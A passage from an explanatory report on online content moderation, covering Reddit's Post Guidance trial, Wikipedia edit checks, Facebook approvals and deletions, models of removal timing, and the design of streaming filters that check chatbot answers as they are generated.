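| Posts left standing | +5.8% | +0.6% to +11.2% |
| Removals by AutoModerator | −34.9% | −37.0% to −32.8% |
| Reports from other users | −9.4% | −14.4% to −4.1% |
| Removals by Reddit's own staff | −9.2% | −17.3% to −0.4% |
| Removals by human moderators | +2.7% | −1.7% to +7.2% |

AutoModerator's removals fell by far the most, as one would expect if moderators had given both programs similar rules. Reports and staff removals, which each fell by about 9%, are better signs of harm, since readers report posts that bother them and Reddit's staff enforce site-wide rules. The staff figure is weak evidence, because it would not be statistically significant after the paper's correction for testing several outcomes.

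Users with Post Guidance also received 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes on their posts, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher quality. But posts from the two groups competed for attention in the same communities, so some of the gain may have come from drawing attention away from the control group's posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could shrink if everyone had the feature.

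### What the trial can show about timing

Post Guidance worked alongside AutoModerator and human moderators, so the trial can't show what would happen if a community relied on early checks alone. It also didn't measure how many people saw the removed posts before they disappeared, which makes it hard to judge how much harm the feature prevented. AutoModerator acts almost as soon as a user submits a post, so if a rule would catch the post either way, checking it earlier may protect readers very little. In those cases, the feature mainly helps authors, who learn what to fix, and moderators, who have fewer automatic removals to review.

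Early checks would protect readers more if they stopped text that otherwise stays up until a person notices it. But a word list that misses an insult after submission will also miss it in a draft. To stop more insults, moderators would need a better classifier or a warning that changes the writer's mind, and the trial didn't test either.

The 33 communities were also favourable places to test the feature. They were the first to adopt it and write at least two rules. Reddit employees had invited some of them to join, helped moderators learn the tool and sometimes improved their rules. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Reddit during the research. The trial covered only the desktop website, not its old design or the mobile app.

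Results varied widely between communities. The increase in surviving posts was larger where moderators had written more than seven rules, and where AutoModerator had previously acted on more than 8% of posts. Those moderators had more rules that a program could check, which may explain the difference. But nobody assigned communities to write more rules, so something else about them could also explain it. Newcomers and regular visitors responded about equally, which is surprising for a feature that teaches people the rules.

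### Did users learn to slip past AutoModerator?

Removals by human moderators did not fall, which puzzled the researchers. They suggested that two effects might cancel out. Some users would see that a post broke the rules and give up, which should reduce removals. Others would learn from the message what the software was looking for and alter the post just enough to get past AutoModerator, leaving a moderator to remove it. For example, someone who learns that a word is forbidden might put punctuation between its letters.

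To test this, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the users who had submitted a post. Among them, those with Post Guidance had 17.7% more removals by moderators than those without it. The researchers took this as a sign that both effects were present, but warned that the comparison could be biased.

The bias is serious because Post Guidance affects who submits a post. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but only the group with Post Guidance lost people who gave up after seeing a message, so the remaining users in the two groups are no longer comparable.

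This can produce a rise even if nobody rewords a post to evade the rules. In an invented example, 100 users without Post Guidance submit one post each. AutoModerator removes 30 posts and moderators remove 14 others, which is 14 moderator removals per 100 submitters. Another 100 similar users have Post Guidance. Fifteen of the 30 whose posts AutoModerator would have removed give up instead, and everyone else behaves as before. Moderators still remove 14 posts, but there are only 85 submitters, so the rate rises by 18%, to 16.5 per 100.

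In the trial's main results, submitted posts fell by 13.0% and moderator removals rose by 2.7%, so removals per submitted post rose by about 18% (1.027 ÷ 0.870 = 1.18). The paper's 17.7% figure concerns users rather than posts, but it is close enough to this rate that it adds little evidence of evasion.

Post Guidance can also give moderators more to remove without anyone acting in bad faith. If AutoModerator deletes a post for lacking a question mark, a moderator may never have to decide whether it is off-topic. With Post Guidance, the author can add the question mark before posting, so the post gets through and a moderator may then remove it as off-topic. This could also explain why moderator removals rose in communities that had used AutoModerator heavily, relative to other communities. The researchers suggest that people acting in bad faith caused that rise.

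It is still plausible that users evade the rules, and comparing their drafts with their final posts would be a better way to check. The Twitter experiment included this comparison for a sample of revised replies, and it revealed many disguised swear words.

The same problem affects a more favorable result. Among users who submitted a post, those with Post Guidance were active in the community on 14.0% more days. Among all users, those with Post Guidance were active on 1.4% fewer days, a difference that chance could explain. People who give up at the first message are probably less committed to the community, so leaving them out makes the Post Guidance group look more active.

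Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that Post Guidance suits people who want to follow the rules, and AutoModerator those who don't, such as spammers. This seems sensible however one reads the 17.7%, because showing spammers which phrase triggered a block helps them avoid it.

### Reddit's move towards language models

Reddit has extended these checks since the trial. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that Post Guidance could check links against a community's rules and scan the titles of image posts. According to Reuters, Reddit has also tested a "rules check" in its iPhone and Android apps, which the trial left out.

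A larger change is Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge posts by intent instead of keywords. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes a plan for Rules Hub, Post and Comment Guidance and Safety Filters to eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement tools. Android Authority (2026) reports that Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities and made it available to new communities, but doesn't consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. Moderators can let Rules Hub remove posts automatically.

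A language model could apply rules such as "be kind", which would make these checks address harmful text much more directly. It might also recognise a forbidden word with punctuation between the letters. But moderators can read a list of words and know what it will catch, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warned that more complex models could reduce that control. The 2023 results come from checks that used simple patterns, so they don't show whether people would accept a model's judgement of their tone as readily as a reminder about a question mark.

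### Wikipedia's checks during editing

Wikipedia has long used edit filters, which are rules written by experienced volunteers that run when someone tries to save an edit. A filter can record or tag the edit and let it through, warn the editor, or disallow the edit. Volunteers use filters mainly against vandalism and spam. A filter that disallows an edit works like a blocking rule in Post Guidance, except that it acts when the editor tries to save.

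Edit Check is a newer set of prompts meant to help inexperienced editors. One of them, Reference Check, appears when someone starts to publish an edit that adds more than 50 characters without citing a source. The person can add a source, or decline and choose a reason.

Neisler (2024), in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, reports a randomised trial in 11 language editions of Wikipedia from 18 February to 4 April 2024. Neisler works for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia and developed the check. The trial counted how many edits other people reverted, or undid, within 48 hours. These are the results for published edits that met the conditions for the prompt:

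| | Without Reference Check | With Reference Check |
|---|---|---|
| Published edits | 9,078 | 8,255 |
| Reverted within 48 hours | 2,320 (25.6%) | 1,934 (23.4%) |
| Not reverted | 6,758 | 6,321 |

The share of edits that were reverted fell by 2.2 percentage points, but the number that were not reverted also fell, by 437. The groups published almost the same number of new-content edits that did not meet the conditions (1,797 without the check and 1,817 with it), so unequal group sizes are unlikely to explain the difference. Comparing only the percentages of reverted edits would hide this loss, because they leave out abandoned edits.

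The number of surviving new-content edits on Wikipedia that included a new source more than doubled, from 2,061 to 4,275. An encyclopedia might reasonably prefer 6,321 better-sourced edits to 6,758 mostly unsourced ones, but that judgement about quality would not transfer easily to a discussion forum.

The contrast with Reddit probably has two causes. Adding a question mark takes a second, while finding a source may take several minutes. More importantly, Reddit's communities removed over half of the control group's posts, so an early check could save many posts from removal. Wikipedia's editors reverted only 26.7% of the control group's unsourced edits. A site is more likely to lose text that would have stayed up if it enforces a rule before publication but rarely enforces it afterwards.

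Neisler's figures also show how comparing people after a prompt has changed their behaviour can mislead. With Reference Check, the revert rate fell overall, but it rose both among edits with a new source (from 9.6% to 14.8%) and among edits without one (from 26.7% to 29.1%). The check had persuaded many people to add sources, including people whose edits were weaker than those of editors who had added one unprompted. The edits still without a source probably included a larger share of bad ones. Looking only at the separate revert rates would therefore give the false impression that the check had made edits worse.

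English Wikipedia held its own trial from 8 November to 8 December 2025. In an early look at the data, the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) found that other editors reverted 25.3% of edits that triggered the check, compared with 29.3% of similar edits in the control group. The final results, in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* (2025), separate desktop computers from phones:

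| | Desktop, without | Desktop, with | Mobile, without | Mobile, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to publish that succeeded | 94.0% | 87.6% | 74.1% | 69.4% |
| Published edits reverted within 48 hours | 24.5% | 22.1% | 43.6% | 33.3% |
| Surviving edits per 100 attempts (estimate) | 71 | 68 | 42 | 46 |

The last row is the share of attempts that succeeded multiplied by the share of published edits that nobody reverted. By this rough estimate, the check seems to have reduced good edits slightly on desktop and increased them slightly on phones, where almost nobody in the control group had added a source. The fall in completed edits was statistically significant, but the lower revert rates were not in the Foundation's strictest analysis.

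Editors' answers give some idea of how often the prompt appears by mistake. In Neisler's trial, 6.6% declined to add a source because they thought the text didn't need one. After a later change to the conditions for showing the prompt, it appeared in 46.4% more editing sessions, but the Wikimedia Foundation found that the share declining for this reason was almost the same (6.5%). The revert rate for new content rose by 19%, but the comparison had no control group, so other changes on Wikipedia may have been responsible.

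Tone Check comes closer to judging harmful wording. It uses a language model to detect promotional or otherwise biased language and asks inexperienced editors to reconsider it. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* (2025) describes a trial that began in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions of Wikipedia. The Foundation decided beforehand to pause wider use if completed edits fell by 20% or more. Setting this limit in advance makes it harder to excuse a loss of edits after seeing an improvement in quality.

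In early data from the trial, 24.7% of edits with several prompts were reverted, compared with 13.8% of edits with one. Someone who writes several biased passages gets more prompts and is also more likely to have the edit reverted, so the difference doesn't mean that repeated prompts made the edits worse.

### Holding posts for approval

When a post is held for approval, a moderator decides whether it appears, instead of the writer. In their earlier study of Facebook Groups, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed groups for four weeks before and after administrators turned on post approvals, and compared them with matched groups that had not turned them on. They dropped 1,426 of the 8,767 groups that had adopted approvals because they found no good match for them.

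Groups that switched on approvals went from roughly 80 published posts a day to around 30, while the matched groups had no such fall. Part of the drop happened because members submitted fewer posts, going from 76 a day at first to 58 a day four weeks later. On average, groups approved about 63% of what members submitted.

Comments per post rose from 7.6 to 13.4, but there were far fewer posts, so total comments fell from 402 a day to 233. Some administrators may have wanted quieter groups.

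Reports also fell sharply, from about 0.75% of posts to 0.10%, compared with a fall from 0.78% to 0.60% in the matched groups. A hold should reduce reports, since a moderator has already looked at every post that members can see. But reports were rare to begin with. At 80 posts a day, 0.60% is about one reported post every two days. The groups published about 50 fewer posts a day, or roughly a hundred fewer for each reported post they avoided.

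That ratio makes holds look worse than they are, because members don't report everything that moderators would want to keep out. Many of the missing posts may have been spam. Still, a group can lose a lot of ordinary posting when it holds everyone's posts to stop a few offensive ones. Holding only the posts that a classifier flags would affect fewer people, but it would let through whatever the classifier missed.

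Even approved posts waited an average of more than 2.7 hours in half of the groups, and more than 5.75 hours in a quarter of them. Such a delay is a nuisance for an advertisement for a used bicycle, but it can make a warning about a blocked road useless.

Moderators' total time in the group did not rise significantly on average, but the share leaders spent on moderation tools rose from about 25% to about 45%. Groups that adopted approvals also tended to appoint more leaders. Each leader spent more time than before in the largest groups and less in the smallest. Post Guidance moves some of this work to the people writing posts.

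This study is weaker evidence than the Reddit trial because administrators chose when to turn on approvals. Even so, the drop in published posts is hard to explain without that setting. Some of the fall in reports might have happened anyway, and four weeks is too short to tell whether people who stopped posting came back.

Researchers have also studied holds by submitting their own posts. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, submitted 1,200 posts to 100 Chinese social media sites and recorded which ones appeared. They randomly varied the content, for example by supporting or criticising the government. Sixty-six of the sites held at least some posts for review. In all, 40% of the posts went into review, and 63% of those never appeared.

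The researchers varied the content of the posts at random so they could test which kinds the sites suppressed. Because they wrote all the posts themselves, the study could not show how holding posts for review changes what people write. The sites were also enforcing political censorship, so the number of posts they stopped does not measure how much harm they prevented. About a quarter of the submitted posts disappeared in review, and a researcher who collected only published posts would have had no record of them.

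## What does removing posts after publication achieve?

Removing a post can make its author less likely to break the rules soon afterwards, and in short conversations it can improve other people's behaviour too. It protects readers less well, because most of them usually see a post within hours. In two studies of news publishers' Facebook pages, removals in ordinary times prevented 21% to 30% of the likes, comments and shares that researchers expected the posts to receive.

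### Comments on either side of a threshold

People who post threats differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show what a deletion does. A platform could solve this by deleting threats at random, but it would have to leave some up on purpose. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) avoided this problem in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, a study of 412 million public comments that US adults posted on Facebook from June to August 2022.

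Facebook scores each comment with a classifier for violence and incitement. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, and readers can see it only by changing a setting to show all comments. If the score passes a second, higher threshold, Facebook immediately deletes the comment without leaving any sign of it for other users, and warns the author.

Suppose the threshold for deletion is 0.90. A comment that scores 0.901 is almost the same as one that scores 0.899, and the commenters don't know which side they are on. If the first commenter then behaves better than the second, the deletion is the likely reason. Statisticians call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used comments within 0.05 of each threshold and gave the most weight to the closest ones.

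The score doesn't fully determine which comments are deleted, because users may report a comment just below the threshold and other systems may keep one just above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowers later violations by 0.1 per person, each deletion prevents about 0.2 violations.

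### Short threads and long threads

The researchers first looked at what happened in the rest of the thread, meaning all the comments under the same Facebook post. They counted a later comment as a violation if Facebook hid or deleted it. These are the estimated effects of one deletion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Later in the thread | Up to 20 earlier comments | More than 20 earlier comments |
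|---|---|---|
| All comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | +43.2 (−83.0 to +169.4) |
| Violations by anyone | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | +2.3 (−3.0 to +7.6) |
| Violations by people other than the author | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) | +1.4 (−4.0 to +6.7) |

Short threads where the comment scored just below the threshold went on to receive about 28 more comments on average, including 1.5 violations. Deleting the comment prevented more than half of the later violations, but it also cut the number of later comments by almost half, so much of the improvement came from people commenting less. By these figures, violations fell from roughly 5 per 100 comments to 4.

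The results for long threads are too uncertain to show whether deletion works there. The interval for violations includes both a substantial rise and a fall three times as large as the one in short threads. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that one comment matters less when readers have at least 20 others to look at. This is plausible, but their data can't confirm it.

Most of the fall in short threads remained even when the researchers excluded the person who wrote the deleted comment. The other participants received no warning and saw no trace of the deletion, so fear of punishment can't explain why they behaved better. More likely, they never saw the threat and had nothing to answer. If so, the benefit depends on Facebook acting immediately. If a threat stays up for a day, people have time to post angry replies before Facebook deletes it.

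Hiding comments had no detectable effect at the threshold for hiding, which was lower than the one for deletion, even though the researchers had over four times as many short threads to study. Comments near the lower threshold were milder, so hiding them may have removed less provocation. Comments just below the deletion threshold were still hidden, so the deletion results compare deleting a comment with hiding it. The benefit of deleting a comment over leaving it fully visible could be larger.

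### What authors do next

Deletion also changed how offenders behaved afterwards. In the following week, first-time offenders just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments and posts and committed 0.23 violations on average. Deletion reduced activity by 4.6 comments and posts and violations by 0.12. Over 28 days, the fall in activity was no longer statistically significant, but the fall in violations was 0.19. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules without reducing how much they commented for long.

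These are running totals, so about 0.12 of the 0.19 prevented violations came in the first week. If the effect had stayed as strong, the total after four weeks would have been closer to 0.47. The deterrent seems to have weakened quickly, although authors didn't later commit extra violations to make up for the prevented ones. This comparison is rough because the researchers could follow fewer people for the full four weeks.

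Facebook also suspended repeat offenders for a day. Deletion prevented 0.28 violations by these users over 28 days, not counting the suspension itself, but the estimate is imprecise (0.07 to 0.48).

The results from Facebook's deletions and Twitter's prompt are hard to compare directly. Facebook's deletions halved a user's violations for a week, while Twitter's prompt reduced offensive replies by 6.4%. The Twitter figure covers six weeks and includes many replies that could never have triggered a prompt. Facebook's deletions also came with a formal warning, and the two studies measured different kinds of rule-breaking.

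The Facebook results cover only comments close to the threshold, so they don't show how people respond when Facebook deletes an obvious threat. As in the Twitter experiment, people could also seem to behave better when they had only disguised their violations, because the count includes only what Facebook caught. One of the three researchers, Cheng, worked at Meta.

### Removals by human moderators

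Volunteer moderators usually take longer than a classifier. On ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum, they removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018, and about 40% of the removals took more than two hours. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) used these delays to work out how removal affects an author's behaviour.

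Authors broke fewer rules, swore less and persuaded more people after one of their comments was removed than before, but the removal may not have caused the change. Their rate of violations had been climbing until the removed comment, and someone who writes a comment at their angriest will probably calm down afterwards even if no moderator steps in.

Srinivasan and colleagues separated the effect of removal from the effect of cooling off by matching commenters whose comments were removed after slightly different delays. Imagine that Ana and Ben each post a rude comment at noon, and that moderators remove Ana's at 3:00 and Ben's at 3:20. Both also post comments at 2:30 and 3:10. By 3:10, only Ana has had a comment removed. If she improves more than Ben between 2:30 and 3:10, the removal probably made the difference, since both had the same time to cool off.

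The researchers matched 1,139 pairs of comments from the discussion where the removal happened and 775 from other discussions. In both settings, authors were less likely to break a rule in their first comment after a removal. Their swearing didn't change detectably, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that authors became more persuasive or more engaged. In the original discussion, authors wrote longer comments after a removal, but so did the matched authors whose removals came later, so a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading about the removal's effect on length.

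This method measures only one comment before the removal and one after, and only for people active enough to comment during the delay. It also works only if delays are unrelated to behaviour, which may not be true if moderators deal with the worst comments first. Close matching reduces that problem but doesn't eliminate it.

People also left ChangeMyView somewhat more often after one of their comments was removed than after other comments, even when the researchers accounted for how active each person had been. The study can't show whether the forum lost troublemakers or people who would have become good contributors.

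### Explaining a removal

Reddit moderators can tell a user why they removed a post. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) linked such explanations to users' later posts and removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, and concluded that educating people can improve a community more than simply punishing them. A companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), found that people who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to be willing to post again.

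Neither result shows how much the explanation contributed. Moderators may take more trouble to explain removals to newcomers who seem to have made an honest mistake, and those newcomers might have improved anyway.

*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a more recent study that supports the same conclusion. Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu studied about 10,000 Reddit users and 99,000 posts. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes, especially if moderators had explained the decision or pointed them to guidelines. Upvotes measure what a community likes, so they are better evidence that a post fits in than that it is harmless.

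Who sends the explanation may also matter. In *Who, Why, and How* (2026), Zhou, Young and colleagues studied 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They used usernames to classify moderators as bots, individuals or shared team accounts. Users were most likely to keep posting without further trouble after hearing from a bot, and most likely to withdraw after hearing from a team account.

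Zhou and colleagues call the first outcome "compliance", but they calculate it as the chance that someone neither cuts back sharply on posting nor keeps having posts removed. In all three groups, most people had no further removals. Bots therefore seem to do better mainly because fewer people stopped posting, rather than because more people learned the rules. Bots may also handle more of the trivial violations, such as bad formatting, which give people less reason to leave.

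Longer explanations and direct personal address were associated with less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances that the researchers tested remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Moderators also chose the wording themselves, presumably with the offence in mind.

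### Do onlookers learn anything?

Public explanations of why posts were removed might teach the rules to everyone who reads them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, tested this on r/AskReddit and r/science. They identified people who commented in a discussion where a moderator had posted a removal explanation in June 2022, and matched them with similar people who hadn't commented in any such discussion.

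The bystanders posted and interacted more over the following months, but the quality of their posts didn't improve significantly. Since the researchers couldn't see what people read, they assumed that anyone who commented in the discussion had seen the explanation. Some probably hadn't, which would make a real effect harder to detect. The increase in posting is also hard to interpret, because people who join a discussion may already be becoming more active for other reasons.

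Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mind Your Ps and Qs* that onlookers learn so little because they often can't see the removed post, so they don't know what the explanation refers to. Someone who reads "Removed for incivility" under a blank space learns that a rule exists but not what moderators count as uncivil. Shan and Qiu's results are more hopeful, since seeing other people's removals seemed to strengthen the effect of a user's own removal. The two findings are compatible if a stranger's removal means little to people until they have lost a post themselves.

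After a comment was deleted from a short Facebook thread, other participants behaved better, although they saw neither the comment nor an explanation. On Reddit, bystanders could read the explanation for a removal, but their behavior didn't measurably improve. Bystanders may therefore benefit more from not seeing a provocation than from seeing someone else punished. A notice listing the rules did help newcomers on r/science, but they could read it before they wrote anything.

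### How much of the audience is left?

To find out how many readers a removal protects, researchers need to know how many would have seen the post later. Outsiders can't see Facebook's viewing figures, so they count engagement, which includes comments, shares and reactions such as likes.

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) used daily records of posts from 2,551 US news publishers around the time of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. When a post disappeared, they used posts from the same page that stayed up to estimate how much more engagement it would have received. They tested the method by treating 10,000 surviving posts as if they had been removed, and the predicted engagement totals were within 5% of the real ones.

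In the three weeks before the crisis, 3,843 posts disappeared, half of them within about 21 hours of publication. They had already received 3.8 million engagements, and the removals prevented about a million more, or 21.2% of the expected total.

On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of people who denied that Donald Trump had lost the election. Removals then rose from 183 to 575 a day, but many of the posts were already several days old. The share of engagement that removals prevented fell to 14.9%, and for posts more than 30 hours old it was 0.6%.

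Only 61 of the 3,843 posts removed before the crisis had gone viral, defined as receiving at least 14,600 engagements, but they accounted for about 45% of the engagement that removals prevented. They also stayed up longer than other posts. In the hour before its typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary post. Removing one viral post an hour sooner would therefore have prevented about as much engagement as removing 200 ordinary posts an hour sooner.

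These figures exclude posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and may also miss posts that it deleted within hours, because the researchers checked only once a day. The 21.2% therefore describes harmful posts that had already got past Facebook's fastest defences. Page owners also deleted some posts themselves. One organisation told the researchers that it routinely takes down appeals about missing children once the children are found.

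Later measurements gave similar results. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) studied news providers' posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and estimated that removals prevented 24% to 30% of expected engagement. The study followed 2.6 million posts in the summer of 2023, checking English pages every six hours and the others every two (Northeastern University, *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research*, 2025). The more frequent checks make it less likely that the low figure in the Capitol study came from missing the quickest removals.

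Most of the removed posts in the newer study were some kind of spam. Facebook may be faster or slower at removing threats and hate speech, so neither study gives a reliable figure for those. Edelson blames the mismatch between quick recommendations and slow moderation. Goldstein and colleagues suggest narrowing that gap by recommending new posts more slowly or having people review posts that look likely to go viral.

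### The half-life of a post

A short calculation shows why the same delay matters more on some platforms than on others. Suppose that half of a post's remaining views occur every *h* hours. After *h* hours, half of its lifetime views are still to come, and after 2*h* hours, a quarter are. Removal after *t* hours therefore prevents this share of its lifetime views:

share prevented = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

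If *h* is 1 hour, the remaining views halve three times in 3 hours, so removing the post then prevents 12.5% of the views it would have had. If *h* is 24 hours, removing it after 3 hours prevents about 92%.

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, quote estimates of the half-life of posts on several platforms. Putting them into the formula gives:

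| Platform | Half-life | Prevented by removal after 3 hours | Prevented by removal after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | 0.6% | Almost nothing |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 30% | Less than 0.01% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 90% | 44% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 99% | 92% |

The last column is too pessimistic for Twitter and Facebook, because interest in a post doesn't keep halving at the same rate. In the newer Facebook study, posts took a median of three hours to receive half of their engagement. If the remaining engagement had kept halving every three hours, posts would have received 99.998% of the total within 48 hours, but they received only 83.5%. This is partly because the figures combine posts that fade quickly with posts that fade slowly. A post can also gain new readers on its second day if a popular account shares it.

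Removal times also vary, and the average delay doesn't show how many posts moderators remove early, when removal prevents the most views. With a half-life of 3 hours, moderators who removed every post after exactly 24 hours would prevent only 0.4% of views. If they instead removed posts at random moments, with the same chance in every hour and an average delay of 24 hours, they would prevent 15%. This figure comes from averaging the formula over all those delays, which gives *h* ÷ (*h* + 0.69 × average delay). Nearly all of the improvement comes from posts that moderators happen to remove in the first few hours.

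### Posts that lead to other posts

The half-life formula counts views of one post, but a harmful post can also prompt more posts. Schneider and Rizoiu's model includes these, with each post in the chain directly prompting an average of *n* more. If *n* is below 1, the chain eventually ends, and the expected number of posts, including the original, is 1 ÷ (1 − *n*).

This makes late removal more useful for content that spreads well. Suppose removal comes so late that it prevents only a tenth of the direct responses to each post:

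| | Spreads well | Spreads poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct responses per post without removal | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Expected total without removal | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Direct responses per post with removal | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Expected total with removal | 3.57 | 1.56 |
| Reduction in the total | 29% | 6% |

The removal is equally late in both columns, but in the first it breaks many more links further down the chain.

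Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022 with the hashtags #climatescam and #americafirst. For typical conditions in each discussion, it predicted that removal after 24 hours would reduce harmful posts by 29% for #climatescam and 13% for #americafirst. These reductions seem surprisingly high for discussions in which half of the responses to a post arrived within about 7 and 14 minutes.

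The model uses a power law, under which responses slow down sharply but continue for a long time. According to its equations, about 14% of direct responses to a typical #climatescam post are still to come after 24 hours, whereas steady halving every seven minutes would leave almost none. The case for removing a day-old tweet therefore depends heavily on these late responses, and less on the half-life.

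The predictions also assume that the platform finds and removes every harmful knock-on post after the same delay. A platform that removes the original but misses half of the knock-on posts would achieve less than predicted. The researchers estimated how fast posts spread using all tweets under the two hashtags, without checking which were harmful.

### Delays longer than a day

Platforms can take much longer than 24 hours to remove illegal content. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined reports that five platforms filed with the European Union in 2024. The expected time from publication to removal was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

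YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright claims, which made up 92% of its cases. For hate speech, the expected delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok, a much smaller gap than in their overall figures. The data also cover only content that platforms explicitly labeled illegal. Platforms file more than 99% of their moderation decisions as breaches of their own terms, and may handle those cases faster.

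Truong and colleagues then simulated how delays in removal affect exposure. They built a network of 10,006 accounts from real Twitter connections, let posts spread through it, and varied the average time before illegal posts were removed. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal prevented at least 95% of exposure. At one day it prevented about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made almost no difference to how much illegal content was circulating.

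The simulation's 60% is much higher than the 21% that Goldstein and colleagues measured on Facebook, where the median delay was also about a day. The difference may arise because posts circulate longer in the simulation. The formula for varying delays gives 59% with a half-life of 24 hours, which is far longer than the estimates for Facebook. The simulation is therefore better evidence that speed matters than it is a guide to how many people a particular delay would protect.

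Another simulation suggests that estimates based on past data can overstate the effect of removal. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) modeled Italian discussions of Covid vaccines on Twitter and compared two ways of estimating the effect of banning accounts that spread low-quality information. The most effective bans looked better when the accounts were deleted from a finished record than when the simulation continued without them, because the remaining users then reshared more of other people's low-quality posts. The study tested bans rather than the removal of single posts, but something similar could happen on Facebook if people who don't see a removed post spend the time on another that is just as bad.

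Speeding up the final decision would have a limited effect, because much of the delay seems to come earlier, while the post is public and nobody has flagged it. Platforms already report a median response of under 24 hours once someone notifies them of illegal content. Schneider and Rizoiu treated 24 hours as the EU's deadline, but Truong and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act, the law behind these reports, only requires platforms to act "expeditiously". To shorten the period before a post is flagged, a platform has to detect harmful posts without waiting for a complaint. If a classifier can do that reliably within minutes of publication, the platform could often run the same check before anyone sees the post.

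## How does a filter judge a chatbot's answer before it is finished?

Published designs for streaming filters differ in how often they check an answer and in what their scores mean.

A chatbot's operator is better placed to act early than a social platform, because every token passes through the operator's servers before the user sees it. A filter that checks only whole answers makes poor use of this advantage, because the operator must either delay the answer or show it unchecked. At 40 tokens a second, a 600-token answer would be delayed by 15 seconds. A streaming filter avoids that choice by checking the text as it is generated, but it has to judge sentences before they are complete.

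### How often to check

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter by its checking schedule, the list of points in an answer at which it runs. For an answer of *T* tokens, a filter that checks every token has the schedule (1, 2, …, *T*) and runs *T* times, while a whole-answer filter has the schedule (*T*) and runs once. Any other schedule falls between these two.

Frequent checks can catch harm sooner, but they force the filter to judge fragments. "You can kill the" might continue with "process" or "guard". *FreoStream* (2026) identifies the lack of tokens not yet generated as the basic limit of streaming filters. Frequent checks also create more chances for a false positive, because if a filter stops an answer at the first high score, one wrong score is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

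The simplest way to check an unfinished answer is to send everything written so far to a filter built for whole answers, every few tokens. Unless the filter stores its earlier work, it has to reread the whole text at each check. With a check every 32 tokens, an answer of 1,024 tokens needs 32 checks, and the filter reads 16,896 tokens in total. A filter built for streaming keeps its internal state between tokens, so it reads each token once.

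Such repeated checks also tend to stop answers late. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to training only on complete answers, which leads a classifier to treat a fragment as if it were complete. Developers therefore need to train filters on unfinished text, but most datasets label whole answers as harmful or harmless without marking which word made an answer harmful. The designs differ largely in how they make up for these missing labels.

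To compare the stopping rules, suppose a user asks what happens if bleach and vinegar mix, and the chatbot writes this harmless answer: "Mixing bleach with vinegar releases chlorine gas. Even a small amount can burn your lungs. If it happens, leave the room and open a window. Keep the bottles on separate shelves." The scores below are invented, the threshold is 0.5, and each word counts as one token. The scores illustrate how the rules work and can't be used to judge which filter is more accurate.

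### Counting harmful tokens

The Streaming Content Monitor, built by Li and colleagues, gives each new token a score between 0 and 1:

score of token *i* = P(the answer is harmful | the request and tokens 1 to *i*)

A token counts as harmful if its score reaches the threshold, and the monitor ends the answer at the *k*th harmful token. With a larger *k*, the monitor stops fewer harmless answers by mistake but misses more harmful ones. Li and colleagues suggest a small *k* for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where wrongly stopped answers annoy people.

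Suppose that "chlorine", "gas" and "burn" score above 0.5 in the bleach answer. With *k* = 4, the answer finishes, but with *k* = 3, the monitor stops it at "burn". The user has learned how to produce the gas but not that they should leave the room, so cutting off a harmless answer can make it more dangerous.

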